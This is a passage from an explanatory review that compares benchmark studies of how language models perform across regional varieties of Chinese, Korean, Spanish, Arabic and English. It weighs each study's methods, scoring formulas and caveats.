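A₁ is the accuracy on questions with one correct option, and so on. Singapore's average rose to 39.7%, while Taiwan's was 58.8%, so the gap shrank from 29.4 points to 19.1. About a third of the original gap therefore came from the mix of question formats. Also subtracting the 3.9-point difference between the human scores would leave about 15 points, but this is a rough figure because nobody has corrected the human scores in the same way.

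After this correction, Hong Kong comes last, with 35.2%. But the calculation starts from an uncorrected Hong Kong average of 45.3%, while the main results give 39.4%, and the researchers don't explain the difference. So it is unclear which of the two regions is harder for the models.

The regions also have different questions, which is harder to correct. Singapore has 96 questions about food and dining, while no other region has more than 45. Malaysia has 57 about government and public services, compared with Singapore's 35. In an analysis of three models, questions about law and safety were easier than average. Questions about food and everyday social life seemed harder, but that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, Singapore's focus on food made its set of questions harder for the models.

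Even neighbouring regions share few expressions in the test. Singapore and Malaysia overlap most, but only about 2% of their combined vocabulary appears in both sets. The two countries share a good deal of slang, so the 23-point difference between them may depend partly on which expressions their writers happened to choose. There is strong evidence that these models do badly on *RegioZH*'s Singaporean questions, but it is much less certain how much worse they would do on Singaporean Chinese in general.

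### Cantonese and mixed languages

Hong Kong's low scores may not reflect a gap within one language. Most of its questions are in Cantonese, which *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes as mutually unintelligible with Mandarin, so by the test of mutual intelligibility the gap is between two languages. Cantonese speakers usually write formal texts in a standard based on Mandarin, and many look down on written Cantonese as informal or vulgar, so models have little of it to learn from.

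The Hong Kong questions differ from the other regions' in both script and wording. A model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, and the researchers calculated how far each region's texts were from those of the other four, with 0 meaning no difference. In GLM-4, Hong Kong's distance was 1.215. Converting the text to simplified characters cut it to 0.75, and also rewriting it in formal standard Chinese cut it to 0.11. The other regions' distances were below 0.15 when their texts were in simplified characters. That includes Singapore, which had the lowest average score, so a model can represent a region's texts much like those from other regions and still have trouble interpreting them.

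Knowledge of Mandarin helps models with Cantonese to some extent. In *CantoNLU*, Min, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared models on seven Cantonese tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable. Mandarin models with extra training on Cantonese text did best overall, but a Mandarin model without that training was competitive in some settings. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 got 80.8% on *RegioZH*'s Hong Kong questions, almost the same as people. The average for Hong Kong is low, so models must differ greatly on these questions. Whether Cantonese is called a language or a dialect, a reader who sees a single score for "Chinese" may well assume that it covers Hong Kong.

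Singapore's questions aren't purely Chinese either. One begins with someone saying that the *karung guni* uncle has arrived. *Karung guni* is Malay for a gunny sack, and Singaporeans use it for the man who collects old newspapers and broken appliances door to door. Knowing more Chinese wouldn't help a model choose the right replies, which offer him an old appliance or a broken phone, over a wrong one that asks whether he sells snacks.

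But many Singaporeans do mix languages when they write. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) describes a collection of Singaporean chat messages in which every participant used some English, and just over half used English and Chinese but no other language. A test without such mixing would be tidier but less like Singaporean Chinese. Mixing doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for models, because *RegioZH* found no overall link between accuracy and how often a question switched languages.

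### Why the models fail

The researchers ran several follow-up experiments to find out where the models go wrong. In the first, they changed the prompt for five of the models. The original prompt asks the model to choose the correct options and doesn't mention a region. A persona prompt tells it to act as an expert on the language and culture of a named region, such as Singapore. A step-by-step prompt tells it to guess the region, list the local terms with their standard equivalents, and then answer.

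The persona prompt raised accuracy in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region, and the step-by-step prompt did so in 14. On average, the persona prompt added 3.8 points for Singapore and 2.8 for Taiwan, so it narrowed the gap between them by only about one point. Models' uncertainty about a question's region therefore explains little of that gap. The text usually contains enough clues to identify the region anyway, since a simple program could do so 94% of the time from surface features and vocabulary. The persona prompt also includes an instruction to explain the choice, which may account for some of the improvement.

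Many of the gains are too small to interpret. The step-by-step prompt took DeepSeek-V3.1 from 71.6% to 72.0%, but shuffling the options moved its score by more than a point. GPT-5.1's rise from 69.9% to 75.4% is more convincing. Since the prompt supplies no facts about any region, the rise suggests that GPT-5.1 already had some knowledge that its answers without the prompt didn't reflect.

For the next experiments the researchers needed access to the models' internal workings, so they used Qwen3, GLM-4 and SeaLLMs. As a model processes a text, it gives each word a weight, called attention, that affects how much the word influences the processing of the rest. In all three models, local terms in the Singaporean questions got more attention than those from the Mainland, Taiwan or Malaysia. Yet the models gave the correct answers to those questions the lowest probability. In GLM-4 it was 7.5%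 for Singapore and 34.1% for Taiwan. (The researchers left Hong Kong out, because almost every word in a Cantonese text could count as local.)

So the models don't skip over the local words, but attention is weak evidence of anything more. A word may get a high weight because it is informative or only because it is unusual, and the researchers caution that attention doesn't show understanding.

They tested understanding more directly by asking the models to explain the local terms after answering. Three other models judged the explanations by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human ones in 87 of 100 cases. When GLM-4 got a Singaporean question wrong, its explanation was correct only 40% of the time, compared with 59% for Taiwanese questions. This fits the idea that the models often don't know what the Singaporean terms mean. Even when GLM-4 answered a Singaporean question correctly,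 its explanation was wrong 31% of the time, so it probably got some answers right through luck or partial knowledge.

In about half of the Mainland questions that GLM-4 got wrong, by contrast, it had explained the terms correctly. These questions contain almost three local terms on average, nearly twice as many as in the other regions, and the researchers suggest that the model understands the terms separately but fails to combine them. The strict marking may also contribute. In the 做工 question, GLM-4 explained the word correctly and found one of the two replies that showed a misunderstanding of it, but it received the same mark as if it had got everything wrong.

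Another experiment measured confidence. Instead of letting a model write an answer, the researchers had it score every possible set of options and converted the scores into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(s(y)/T) / Σ exp(s(y′)/T)

Here s(y) is the model's score for a set of options y, the sum runs over all possible sets, and T is a setting called temperature. A well-calibrated model should be right about 80% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 80%. On the Singaporean questions, Qwen3 gave its top answer an average probability of 79% but was right only 6.4% of the time. Raising T generally makes a model less confident but can't change which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

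The 6.4% is about what guessing would give, and Qwen3 got 36.5% on the same region when it wrote its answers normally, so the experiment may be a poor measure of the model's confidence in ordinary use. Overconfidence also doesn't explain which regions models do badly on. GLM-4 got 39.8% on both Hong Kong and Singapore in the main test, but the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.21 for Hong Kong and 0.66 for Singapore.

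The researchers also converted questions from one script to the other. Switching to simplified characters lowered accuracy on the Hong Kong questions from 10.2% to 8.1%, a difference of 11 questions out of 520, and raised accuracy on the Taiwan questions from 61.0% to 61.6%. Neither change was statistically reliable. The starting figures match those of SeaLLMs, which was already close to guessing on Hong Kong. A better test would use a model that can answer most of the Hong Kong questions before conversion.

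The summary of *RegioZH* names the density of local terms as a consistent predictor of difficulty, but the paper's detailed analysis gives weaker support for this. After correction for testing several features, the density of local terms narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. Only text length was reliably linked to accuracy. Models did better on longer questions, perhaps because these give more context.

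Finally, the three judging models sorted the errors by type. Misunderstood terms made up 52% to 67% of the errors, depending on the model, and missing knowledge of local life made up 18% to 31%. In one question about a first taste of *kopi*, or coffee, the speaker recommends *kopi po*, which is weak. Qwen3 took it for strong black coffee and chose a reply about iced drinks. In a Hong Kong question, the French model Ministral understood that 居屋, a type of subsidised flat, costs less than a private one. But it rejected the replies that mentioned application forms, subsidies and a ballot, although buyers have to deal with all three.

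The judging models agreed with people on 84 of 100 errors, so the broad proportions are probably about right. But they judged each error by the reasoning the tested model wrote down, which may not be what led to its answer. If someone doesn't know what a "white form" is, it can also be hard to say whether they lack a word or a fact about housing in Hong Kong.

The researchers call the internal measurements correlational. Their working hypothesis is that models notice local words but often fail to connect them with local meanings, and then confidently choose a wrong answer. The term explanations best support the claim that models often miss the local meanings. Establishing a cause would require changing one thing and testing the effect, for example by training a model on more Singaporean text and retesting it. The researchers leave such experiments to future work.

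### Taiwan and the Mainland with matched content

*RegioZH* puts Taiwan slightly ahead of the Mainland, and Taiwan's lead grows from 2.8 points to 5.0 with the human scores. Two studies from 2025 compared the same two places using matched material, and both mostly found the Mainland ahead.

Lyu and colleagues gave 11 models the definitions of their 110 terms, in simplified and traditional characters, and asked for the word. The correct answer was the Mainland word for questions in simplified characters and the Taiwanese word for questions in traditional ones. The definitions were the same, so neither region had harder questions. Ten of the models were correct more often in simplified characters. The exception was Breeze, a model for traditional Chinese, which did about equally well in both.

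The models' most common error was using the wrong region's word. For example, a model might call a pineapple *boluo*, the Mainland word, instead of *fengli*, the word used in Taiwan. Each model answered every question 15 times. When the question was in traditional characters, models gave the Mainland word at least three times for an average of 37.5 of the 110 terms. The reverse happened with only 4.4 terms. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 recognised the objects about equally well in both scripts, so their weakness in traditional characters was mostly in vocabulary. The Mainland words for the terms that caused trouble were also relatively common in collections of traditional Chinese text, which may be where the models learned them.

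This test has its own proxy problem, because it treats traditional characters as a sign that the user is Taiwanese. People in Hong Kong also write in traditional characters but use the same word for pineapple as Mainlanders, so an answer the test marks wrong could be correct for them.

The models didn't prefer the Mainland in every task. Lyu and colleagues also showed them lists of 20 names, half from the Mainland and half from Taiwan, and asked which employee seemed best qualified. Most models picked Taiwanese names more often. This task has little to do with understanding, but the result is a reason not to describe the models as simply biased towards the Mainland.

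In the other study, *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) matched real hotel reviews from Booking.com. They formed 22,918 pairs, each with one review by a user from Taiwan and one by a user from the Mainland. The two reviews were of the same hotel, had similar ratings and were about equally long. Six models then predicted each review's rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, from its text.

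The models were usually a little less accurate on the Taiwanese reviews. For reviews of all lengths combined, the gap ranged from about half a point in Taiwan's favour to 2.8 points against it. Of 54 comparisons across different models, formats and review lengths, 38 showed significant differences in accuracy. The direction was consistent, with 36 of the 38 showing lower accuracy on the Taiwanese reviews. These findings are not all independent, because the results for all reviews include those for short and long ones.

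Tang and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the gap. Native speakers rated the Taiwanese reviews as slightly better written, and those reviews mixed scripts and languages less. When the researchers translated Taiwanese reviews into Mainland Mandarin with Google Translate, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Translation should have preserved the opinions in the reviews, so some of the gap probably comes from the words or characters. But translation may also have tidied up the text, and translating in the other direction gave mixed results.

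The researchers asked ten native speakers, five from Mainland China and five from Taiwan, to guess the ratings of 100 reviews, with all the text converted to each reader's own script. They excluded two people whose guesses were far worse than the others'. The remaining eight correctly guessed the ratings of 37.00% of the Mainland reviews and 28.75% of the Taiwanese ones.

That difference of 8.25 points is larger than the gap for any of the models. Subtracting human scores, as in the calculation for *RegioZH*, would therefore turn a small disadvantage for Taiwan into an advantage. Tang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the human result, because people don't normally guess hundreds of ratings. With only eight people and 100 reviews, the result could also differ considerably in another sample. The same caution applies to the human scores in *RegioZH*, although there the adjustment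 is small compared with the gap.

The studies' conflicting results for Taiwan could all be correct. *RegioZH*'s Taiwanese questions may be easier than its Mainland ones. Recognising a word is also easier than choosing it, so a model may correctly identify *fengli* as pineapple and still write *boluo*. *RegioZH* doesn't establish that models serve people in Taiwan better than people on the Mainland.

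### A Taiwanese model in Hong Kong

*Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on HKMMLU, a benchmark of 26,698 questions in 66 subjects, including Hong Kong's law, history and geography. One of the models was Llama-3-Taiwan-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training on traditional Chinese text. Including it tested whether a model with extra training on Taiwanese text also does well on questions about Hong Kong, as one might expect because the two regions share a script.

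The Llama 3 model with Taiwanese training came first when the researchers compared several leading models on a similar Taiwanese exam. On HKMMLU it scored 67.4%, fourth of the 20 models, while the ordinary Llama 3 of the same size scored 59.2%. It was also the best of all the models at translating Mandarin into Cantonese. The researchers write that it "performs poorly" on HKMMLU, but that is true only in comparison with its Taiwanese result. The Taiwanese training seems to have helped a good deal with Hong Kong, though not enough to keep the model in first place.

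Even this comparison is uncertain, because about 31% of HKMMLU's questions come from the Taiwanese exam. HKMMLU leaves out questions about Taiwan and converts the characters to Hong Kong's forms, but the remaining questions may still suit a Taiwanese model. The script made almost no difference, as the 20 models averaged 57.0% on the original questions and 56.7% on a version in simplified characters.

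Cao and colleagues also gave 100 questions about Hong Kong to 24 local people with education beyond secondary school, who averaged 57.9%. DeepSeek-V3, the best model, got 57.0%. That difference is well within the margin of error, though the researchers present it as evidence that the model falls short of local people. People had a clearer lead on the questions in Cantonese, with 63.4% to the model's 59.2%. *RegioZH* reports a similarly small gap on Hong Kong using different questions and a later version of DeepSeek, which got 80.8% while people got 81.5%. No model came that close on Singapore, where even GPT-5.1 was 22 points behind people.

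## Are there similar gaps in Korean, Spanish, Arabic and English?

*RegioZH* has different questions for each region, so part of the gap between Singapore and Taiwan may come from the questions. In *BLEnD* (2024), Myung, Lee and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions, and then asking language models. Three pairs of countries in the test share a language: South and North Korea, Spain and Mexico, and the United States and the United Kingdom.

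### How BLEnD works

People from each place suggested questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country. They turned the rest into templates, such as one about common snacks for preschool children in "your country", then replaced "your country" with the country's name and had native speakers translate the question. Because every question names its country, a gap between two countries can't come from ambiguity about which one is meant.

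To make the answer key, the researchers collected answers from five people per question in each place. Each person could give up to three short answers. If someone didn't know, the researchers discarded the response and collected another, until five people had answered or more than five had failed to. Reviewers from each country then removed nonsensical answers and merged those that meant the same thing.

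South and North Koreans often gave different answers. Asked to name a popular street food, four South Koreans said *tteokbokki* (stir-fried rice cakes), while four North Koreans said tofu rice. Asked which languages schools teach besides English, South Koreans mostly said Japanese and Chinese, and North Koreans said Chinese and Russian. The top answer for street food also differed between Spain (churros) and Mexico (tacos). But in both countries, the most common answers were that schools teach French, that families get together at Christmas, and that parents take their children to the park at weekends.

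A model's short answer counts as correct if it contains any of the answers that people from that country gave. The score for a country is then

S = 100 × (questions with a matching answer) / (all questions counted).

The researchers left out questions that three or more people couldn't answer, and reduced words to their basic forms so that different endings wouldn't matter. They averaged the scores from two prompts, one asking the question directly and one telling the model to answer as a person from the country. The marking is generous because an answer only has to match one of five people's, but it can also be harsh because a good answer that none of the five thought of counts as wrong.

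### South and North Korea

GPT-4, which did best overall, scored 80.95% on questions about South Korea and 49.32% on questions about North Korea, a gap of 31.63 points. For Spain and Mexico, the main text of the paper gives a gap of 4.35 points, but the full results list scores of 79.00% and 77.45%, a gap of 1.55 points. With about 500 questions per country, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly five points, so neither figure is good evidence that GPT-4 knew less about Mexico.

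The researchers also asked the questions in English and made a multiple-choice version in English only. The table shows how many points higher GPT-4 scored on the first country in each pair.

| Pair | Short answers in the local language | Short answers in English | Multiple choice in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and North Korea | 31.6 | 23.1 | 9.5 |
| Spain and Mexico | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
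| United States and United Kingdom | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The Korean gap is narrower in English mainly because GPT-4's score for South Korea fell by 11 points, while its score for North Korea fell by less than three. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options are mostly answers from other countries. The researchers dropped questions that had no typical answer in at least one country. The remaining questions were easier, and a model only had to recognise the right answer, with a 25% chance of guessing it. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the format, but the score for North Korea was lower each time.

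Other models also did worse on North Korea than on South Korea. The average across 16 models was about 64% for South Korea and 42% for North Korea. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on North Korea with 52%, but still scored 27 points lower there than on South Korea. Scores for Spain and Mexico were almost equal, at 69.1% and 68.7%, and several models did slightly better on Mexico.

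The North Korean answer key is the weakest part of this evidence. Only five people supplied it, compared with 91 for Spain and 86 for Mexico. All five were over 40, and three had spent less than half their lives in North Korea, so some of their answers may describe the country as it was years ago. A model with more recent information could lose marks for giving it. A native speaker from the research team also inspected the data for most places, but a South Korean who studies North Korean language inspected the North Korean data.

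South Korea had only five annotators too, but they agreed more often. The most common answer to a question came from an average of 3.16 people out of five across all 16 places, 3.50 in South Korea and 2.93 in North Korea. The greater disagreement among North Koreans may have made their answers harder to predict, but it also left more answers that a model could match, with an average of 3.64 per question compared with 2.83 for South Korea. *RegioZH* has human scores that help to separate hard questions from missing knowledge. BLEnD would need a second group of North Koreans to take the test to make the same distinction.

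The questions weren't always identical, either. One asks which perk employees value most. The South Korean version leaves the answer open, while the North Korean one asks people to choose from social provision, commendations and holidays at a rest home. Naming the options should have made the question easier for a model, so this difference wouldn't explain a low score.

People also examined a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers. When it answered a North Korean question from another country's point of view, that country was usually South Korea. About 18% of the North Korean responses used words that only South Koreans use. Some of these may have expressed the right idea in South Korean vocabulary, which automatic marking would miss. The gap therefore probably reflects both missing knowledge of North Korean life and a tendency to use South Korean words.

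Even with these problems, a gap of 31.63 points is far too large to be chance, and the answer key would have to be wrong very often to explain all of it. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is better evidence that a large gap can exist within one language than of how large the gap is in current models.

The small gap between Spain and Mexico doesn't establish that models know the two countries equally well. Myung and colleagues counted how many words the answers from each pair of places had in common. Spain and Mexico were among the three most similar pairs, as were the United States and the United Kingdom. A model that knew only about Spain could therefore say that Mexican parents take their children to the park and be right. A stricter test would count only the questions on which the two countries' answers differ.

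### Spanish words in 21 countries

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) covered far more of the Spanish-speaking world but tested only vocabulary. The correct answers came from VARILEX, a database of 934 items in which local linguists marked the words that people in each country predominantly use. For a car, it lists *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. In Spain only *coche* is predominant, while in Argentina *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* all are.

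Ten models had to answer as if they came from a given country. For each country, 484 yes-no questions asked whether they would usually use a particular word for a particular thing, and the correct answer was yes for half of the questions. In the multiple-choice format, the models were given all the words for a thing and had to select every word they would use.

Kawasaki scored the yes-no answers with a measure called F1:

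F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P, or precision, is the share of a model's yes answers that are correct. R, or recall, is the share of the questions with a correct answer of yes that it found. For multiple choice, he measured how far the model's set of words overlapped with the correct set. The Jaccard coefficient, J, is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Because some overlap will happen by chance, he adjusted it:

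J_adj = (J − E) / (1 − E), where E ≈ st / (N(s + t) − st)

N is the number of words offered, s is the number of correct ones, t is the number the model chose, and E is roughly the overlap that random choices would produce. Suppose a model answering as an Argentine picks *auto* and *carro* for a car. One word is in both the chosen and correct sets, and four are in at least one of them, so J is 0.25. E is also 0.25, so the adjusted score is 0. If the model picks *auto* and *automóvil* instead, J rises to 0.67 and the adjusted score to 0.56. Any score below 0 counts as 0.

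Here are the results for six of the countries, as scores for GPT-4o and averages for all ten models:

| Country | GPT-4o, yes-no | GPT-4o, multiple choice | Average, yes-no | Average, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Argentina | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Mexico | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
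| Chile | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Spain had the highest score for eight models in the yes-no format and nine in multiple choice. Chile had the lowest multiple-choice score for every model. Other countries' rankings differed between formats. On average, Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony in Africa, came last in yes-no and third in multiple choice.

### Why the two formats disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the models answer yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct on 86% of its yes answers, but it accepted only 1.5% of the words it should have, so its F1 was zero for 15 countries. Ministral 3 8B accepted almost everything. Since half of the correct answers are yes, a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.667, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored higher overall. The yes-no averages therefore depend partly on which countries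 got any yes answers from the models that rarely give them. For Equatorial Guinea, three of the ten models scored zero, but GPT-4o scored higher there than on most other countries.

A model can also use the options in a multiple-choice question to guess the answer. If they include *coche* and *carro*, it can choose the more familiar word, which for many models is probably the one from Spain. This would work well for Equatorial Guinea, whose vocabulary is the third closest to Spain's in the multiple-choice data, even if the model had learned nothing about how people speak there.

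Kawasaki tested these explanations by calculating how well two factors predicted each country's score. The first was the amount of text from the country in CEREAL, a collection of Spanish-language web pages with about 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Spain but only 20 million from Equatorial Guinea. The second was lexical distance, which measures how much the country's vocabulary differs from Spain's. Generally, the amount of text was the stronger predictor in the yes-no format, and lexical distance was stronger in multiple choice. This fits the idea that a model needs to have seen how people in a country use a word to judge it on its own, while choosing between words favours countries whose vocabulary is closer to Spain's.

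The evidence for this is fairly weak because it covers only 21 countries, and nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how closely CEREAL resembles their training data. Kawasaki also measured distance from Spain because models did best there, and Spain is one of the 21 data points, with a distance of zero and the most text. The yes-no format used only 242 of the items, so some of the disagreement may come from the words rather than the format. The formats agree more closely for the better models. The correlation between a model's country rankings in the two formats was 0.83 for Gemini and 0.59 for GPT-4o, but below 0.20 for six of the other models.

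### The puzzle of Chile

Chile has the fourth-largest amount of text in CEREAL, so a shortage of Chilean Spanish on the web doesn't obviously explain its low scores. Kawasaki points to Chile's unusual vocabulary, which is among the furthest from Spain's. But the vocabularies of Colombia and Costa Rica are even further from Spain's in the multiple-choice data, and both countries scored nearly twice as high as Chile on average.

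It is also odd that better models have almost no advantage on Chile. On multiple-choice questions about Spain's vocabulary, GPT-4o scored 0.50 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.25. On Chile's, they scored 0.15 and 0.13. Chileans may use many words that no model has learned, perhaps because people say them more than they write them. But unreliable Chilean labels in the database would also give strong and weak models similarly low scores. Kawasaki acknowledges in general that label problems may contribute to differences between countries.

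An earlier test gives some reason for doubt. *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and ten on vocabulary. The models answered the same questions for each of seven varieties of Spanish, and the correct answers changed with the variety. For example, to hurry someone, a person in Spain would say *corre* ("run"), while a Mexican might say *córrele*.

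All nine models did best on the Spanish of Spain. GPT-4o got 29 of 30 questions right for Spain, 28 for the region around the River Plate in Argentina and Uruguay, and 24 for Chile. It got only 21 for the Andes, for the Spanish-speaking Caribbean islands, and for Mexico and Central America. On Chilean vocabulary it made one mistake in ten questions, although it did very badly on Chile in Kawasaki's test.

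Both results could be right. Ten questions are very few, and some are about famous Chilean words, such as *weón*, an informal word for a friend. The database covers hundreds of everyday things, for which the Chilean words may be more obscure. Models did best on the vocabulary of Spain in both tests, but it is unclear whether Chile is the hardest country.

Average scores for the seven varieties correlated at 0.94 with the amount of text from those countries in CEREAL. That is very high, but a correlation based on seven points can change a lot with one more variety or a few different questions. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues warn that their small test makes the results more variable and may not capture each variety properly. Combining Mexico with Central America also causes problems. The expected words for a bus in that region are *colectivo* or *bus*, but many Mexicans call it a *camión*, which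 means a lorry in Spain.

This is compatible with BLEnD's finding of similar scores for Spain and Mexico, because people in the two countries may do much the same things at weekends and still use different words for a car. Spain and Mexico also have the largest and third-largest amounts of text in CEREAL, so they are a poor guide to how much models know about Bolivia or Honduras. Few readers would see such differences in ordinary model rankings. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) gathers Spanish tests that include material from Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, but its public ranking groups results by language.

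### Standard Arabic and 13 dialects

Models could know about life in an Arab country and still fail to use that knowledge when people speak in dialect. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* with 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, such as one about weddings in the United Arab Emirates. Each conversation ends with three possible replies, only one of which fits the local culture.

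An OpenAI model drafted the conversations in standard Arabic, using an existing set of questions about Arab culture. Two native speakers from each country corrected them and translated them into the local dialect. The annotators later edited the replies to make them similar in length and tone, because the correct one had sometimes stood out. Every conversation exists in both standard Arabic and dialect, so a difference between the two scores mainly reflects the change of variety rather than harder questions.

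| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 60.9% |

On these questions, only smaller models did worse in dialect than in the standard language. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well in both, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that models do worse in dialect.

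These scores combine all 13 countries, so they don't show whether a model understands Jordanians better than Moroccans. But they can be split between local and more widely shared customs, because annotators marked about 40% of the conversations as specific to one country. In standard Arabic, GPT-5 got 90.8% of those right and 96.6% of the others. So for GPT-5, local customs lowered accuracy more than dialect did.

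Writing in dialect appears to be harder for models than understanding it. The researchers asked models to continue a conversation in a given country's dialect, then used a program to identify the variety of each reply. The program recognised the intended dialect in only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's. Some of these failures are probably the program's mistakes, because it identified only 72% and 76% of the models' standard Arabic replies as standard Arabic. A short reply may also be equally natural in several countries.

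The researchers also had models translate the conversations between standard Arabic and dialect, with GPT-5 as one of the judges. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5 gave its own translations into dialect an average of 4.53 and the native speakers' translations 3.86. A model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, so these scores are poor evidence that GPT-5 writes better dialect than people do. On a simpler measure, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with the human version, GPT-5 scored 0.43 for translation into standard Arabic and 0.28 for translation into dialect. But spelling varies more in dialect, so even good translations will match less often.

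### Explaining Saudi expressions

A much harder test covers Saudi Arabia alone. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models 31 open questions written in Saudi dialect. Most are about expressions whose literal meaning is misleading. For example, "May God whiten your face" is a way to thank someone, and an instruction that looks like "blue the grocery" means "dash to the shop".

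Native Saudi experts listed the points that a good answer should make and gave each a weight. After reading a model's answer, scorers added up the points it had made and subtracted penalties for the errors it had introduced:

Score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / (maximum points)

An answer that earns six out of ten points but loses four to penalties would score 20%, and a misleading answer can score below zero. Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. Each model's scores varied so much from question to question that 31 questions aren't enough to rank the four reliably.

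An average of about 50% doesn't mean that models misunderstood half of the expressions. Of the 466 errors scorers found, the largest group (37%) was unclear or misleading explanations and answers in the wrong tone. Another 11% were invented information. Almost a quarter were unnecessary additions or bad formatting, which may have little to do with Saudi Arabic.

The questions were also difficult by design. Before the main test, the researchers tried each one on a model and rewrote or dropped it if the model answered perfectly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it lowers the scores. Perle, the company that produced the benchmark, has not yet published figures on how often different scorers agreed, and Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues say that the largest group of errors relied most on judgement. Their results are good evidence that strong models can explain Saudi expressions badly,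 but they can't establish a gap within Arabic, because nobody asked the same models equally hard questions about Egyptian or Moroccan expressions.

### English-speaking countries

In BLEnD, GPT-4 did almost equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom, scoring slightly higher on the United States in short answers and on the United Kingdom in multiple choice. The average for 16 models was 79.2% for the United States and 76.9% for the United Kingdom. The two countries do differ in ways a model could get wrong. For example, Americans said that families get together at Thanksgiving, while Britons said Christmas. But both countries produce enormous amounts of English text, and their films, news and television reach each other's audiences.

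Scores for these two countries are a poor guide to the rest of the English-speaking world. English is also an official language in Nigeria and India, and BLEnD includes questions about Northern Nigeria and the Indian state of Assam. When asked in English, GPT-4 gave correct short answers to 38% of the questions about Northern Nigeria, 54% of those about Assam and 83% of those about the United Kingdom. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 76%, 72% and 94%, respectively.

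The Nigerian answers came from five speakers of Hausa, the region's main language, and the researchers had them translated, so this is not a clean comparison of English speakers. These five also agreed with each other less than the annotators in any other place, and said "I don't know" most often. But the result matters for someone in Northern Nigeria who uses a model in English, as many educated Nigerians do. A good English score based on American and British life would be a poor measure of how well the model could answer their questions about daily life at home.

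Cultural norms can also vary between English-speaking countries. Myung and colleagues mention CREHate, a dataset in which people from five of these countries judge hate speech in English. Such a test covers what people find offensive, so a model could do well on questions about British holidays and still misjudge which jokes offend British people.

### Reading a dialect and knowing a culture

ReDial, a 2025 test by Lin and colleagues, instead uses ordinary reasoning tasks rewritten in African American Vernacular English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. Kawasaki cites it as evidence that models perform unequally in that variety and standard English. He also cites a Spanish study in which models did worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences varied by region.

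The answers to such tasks don't depend on region, so a lower score in one variety mainly reflects trouble with the wording. But a model that gets every task right may still be unable to answer questions about how Black American families celebrate Juneteenth, the holiday that marks the end of slavery in the United States. A cultural test has to include questions whose answers depend on what people in a particular place or group know, do or value.

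A model can also have one of these abilities without the other. GPT-4 got most of the questions about Northern Nigeria wrong, even though they were in plain English. SILMA-9B chose the right reply to many conversations in standard Arabic, but its score fell seven points when the same conversations were in dialect. The Saudi questions, like those in *RegioZH*, test both abilities at once, so it's unclear from a low score which one the model lacks.

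### Which gaps can be compared?

BLEnD allows the fairest comparison between languages, because its three pairs of countries had nearly the same questions and the same marking. The gap between North and South Korea was the largest in every format, at 10 to 32 points for GPT-4. The gap between Spain and Mexico was two to five points, and the gap between the United States and the United Kingdom was less than one point. The exact size of the Korean gap is uncertain because the group of North Koreans was small and unusual, but it is much more certain that this gap is the largest.

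The comparison between standard Arabic and dialect is the most tightly controlled, since only the wording changes. It measures the effect of dialect, so it can't replace a comparison between two Arab countries. The Spanish vocabulary tests allow fair comparisons within each test, because every country or variety has the same items and the models are told which one they are answering for. But a 0.35 difference in adjusted overlap between Spain and Chile is not the same as a 35-point difference in correct answers.

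The 31.6-point Korean gap is for one model, while the 29.4-point gap between Taiwan and Singapore in *RegioZH* is an average for 11 models, and part of it comes from the mix of question formats. The average Korean gap was about 22 points. The two figures therefore don't show that Korean and Chinese have the same problem to the same degree. Comparing GPT-5's 95% on Arabic conversations with GPT-5.6's 53% on Saudi expressions would be even less fair, because the conversation test has three options to choose from, while the expressions test requires a full explanation and leaves out questions that proved too easy.

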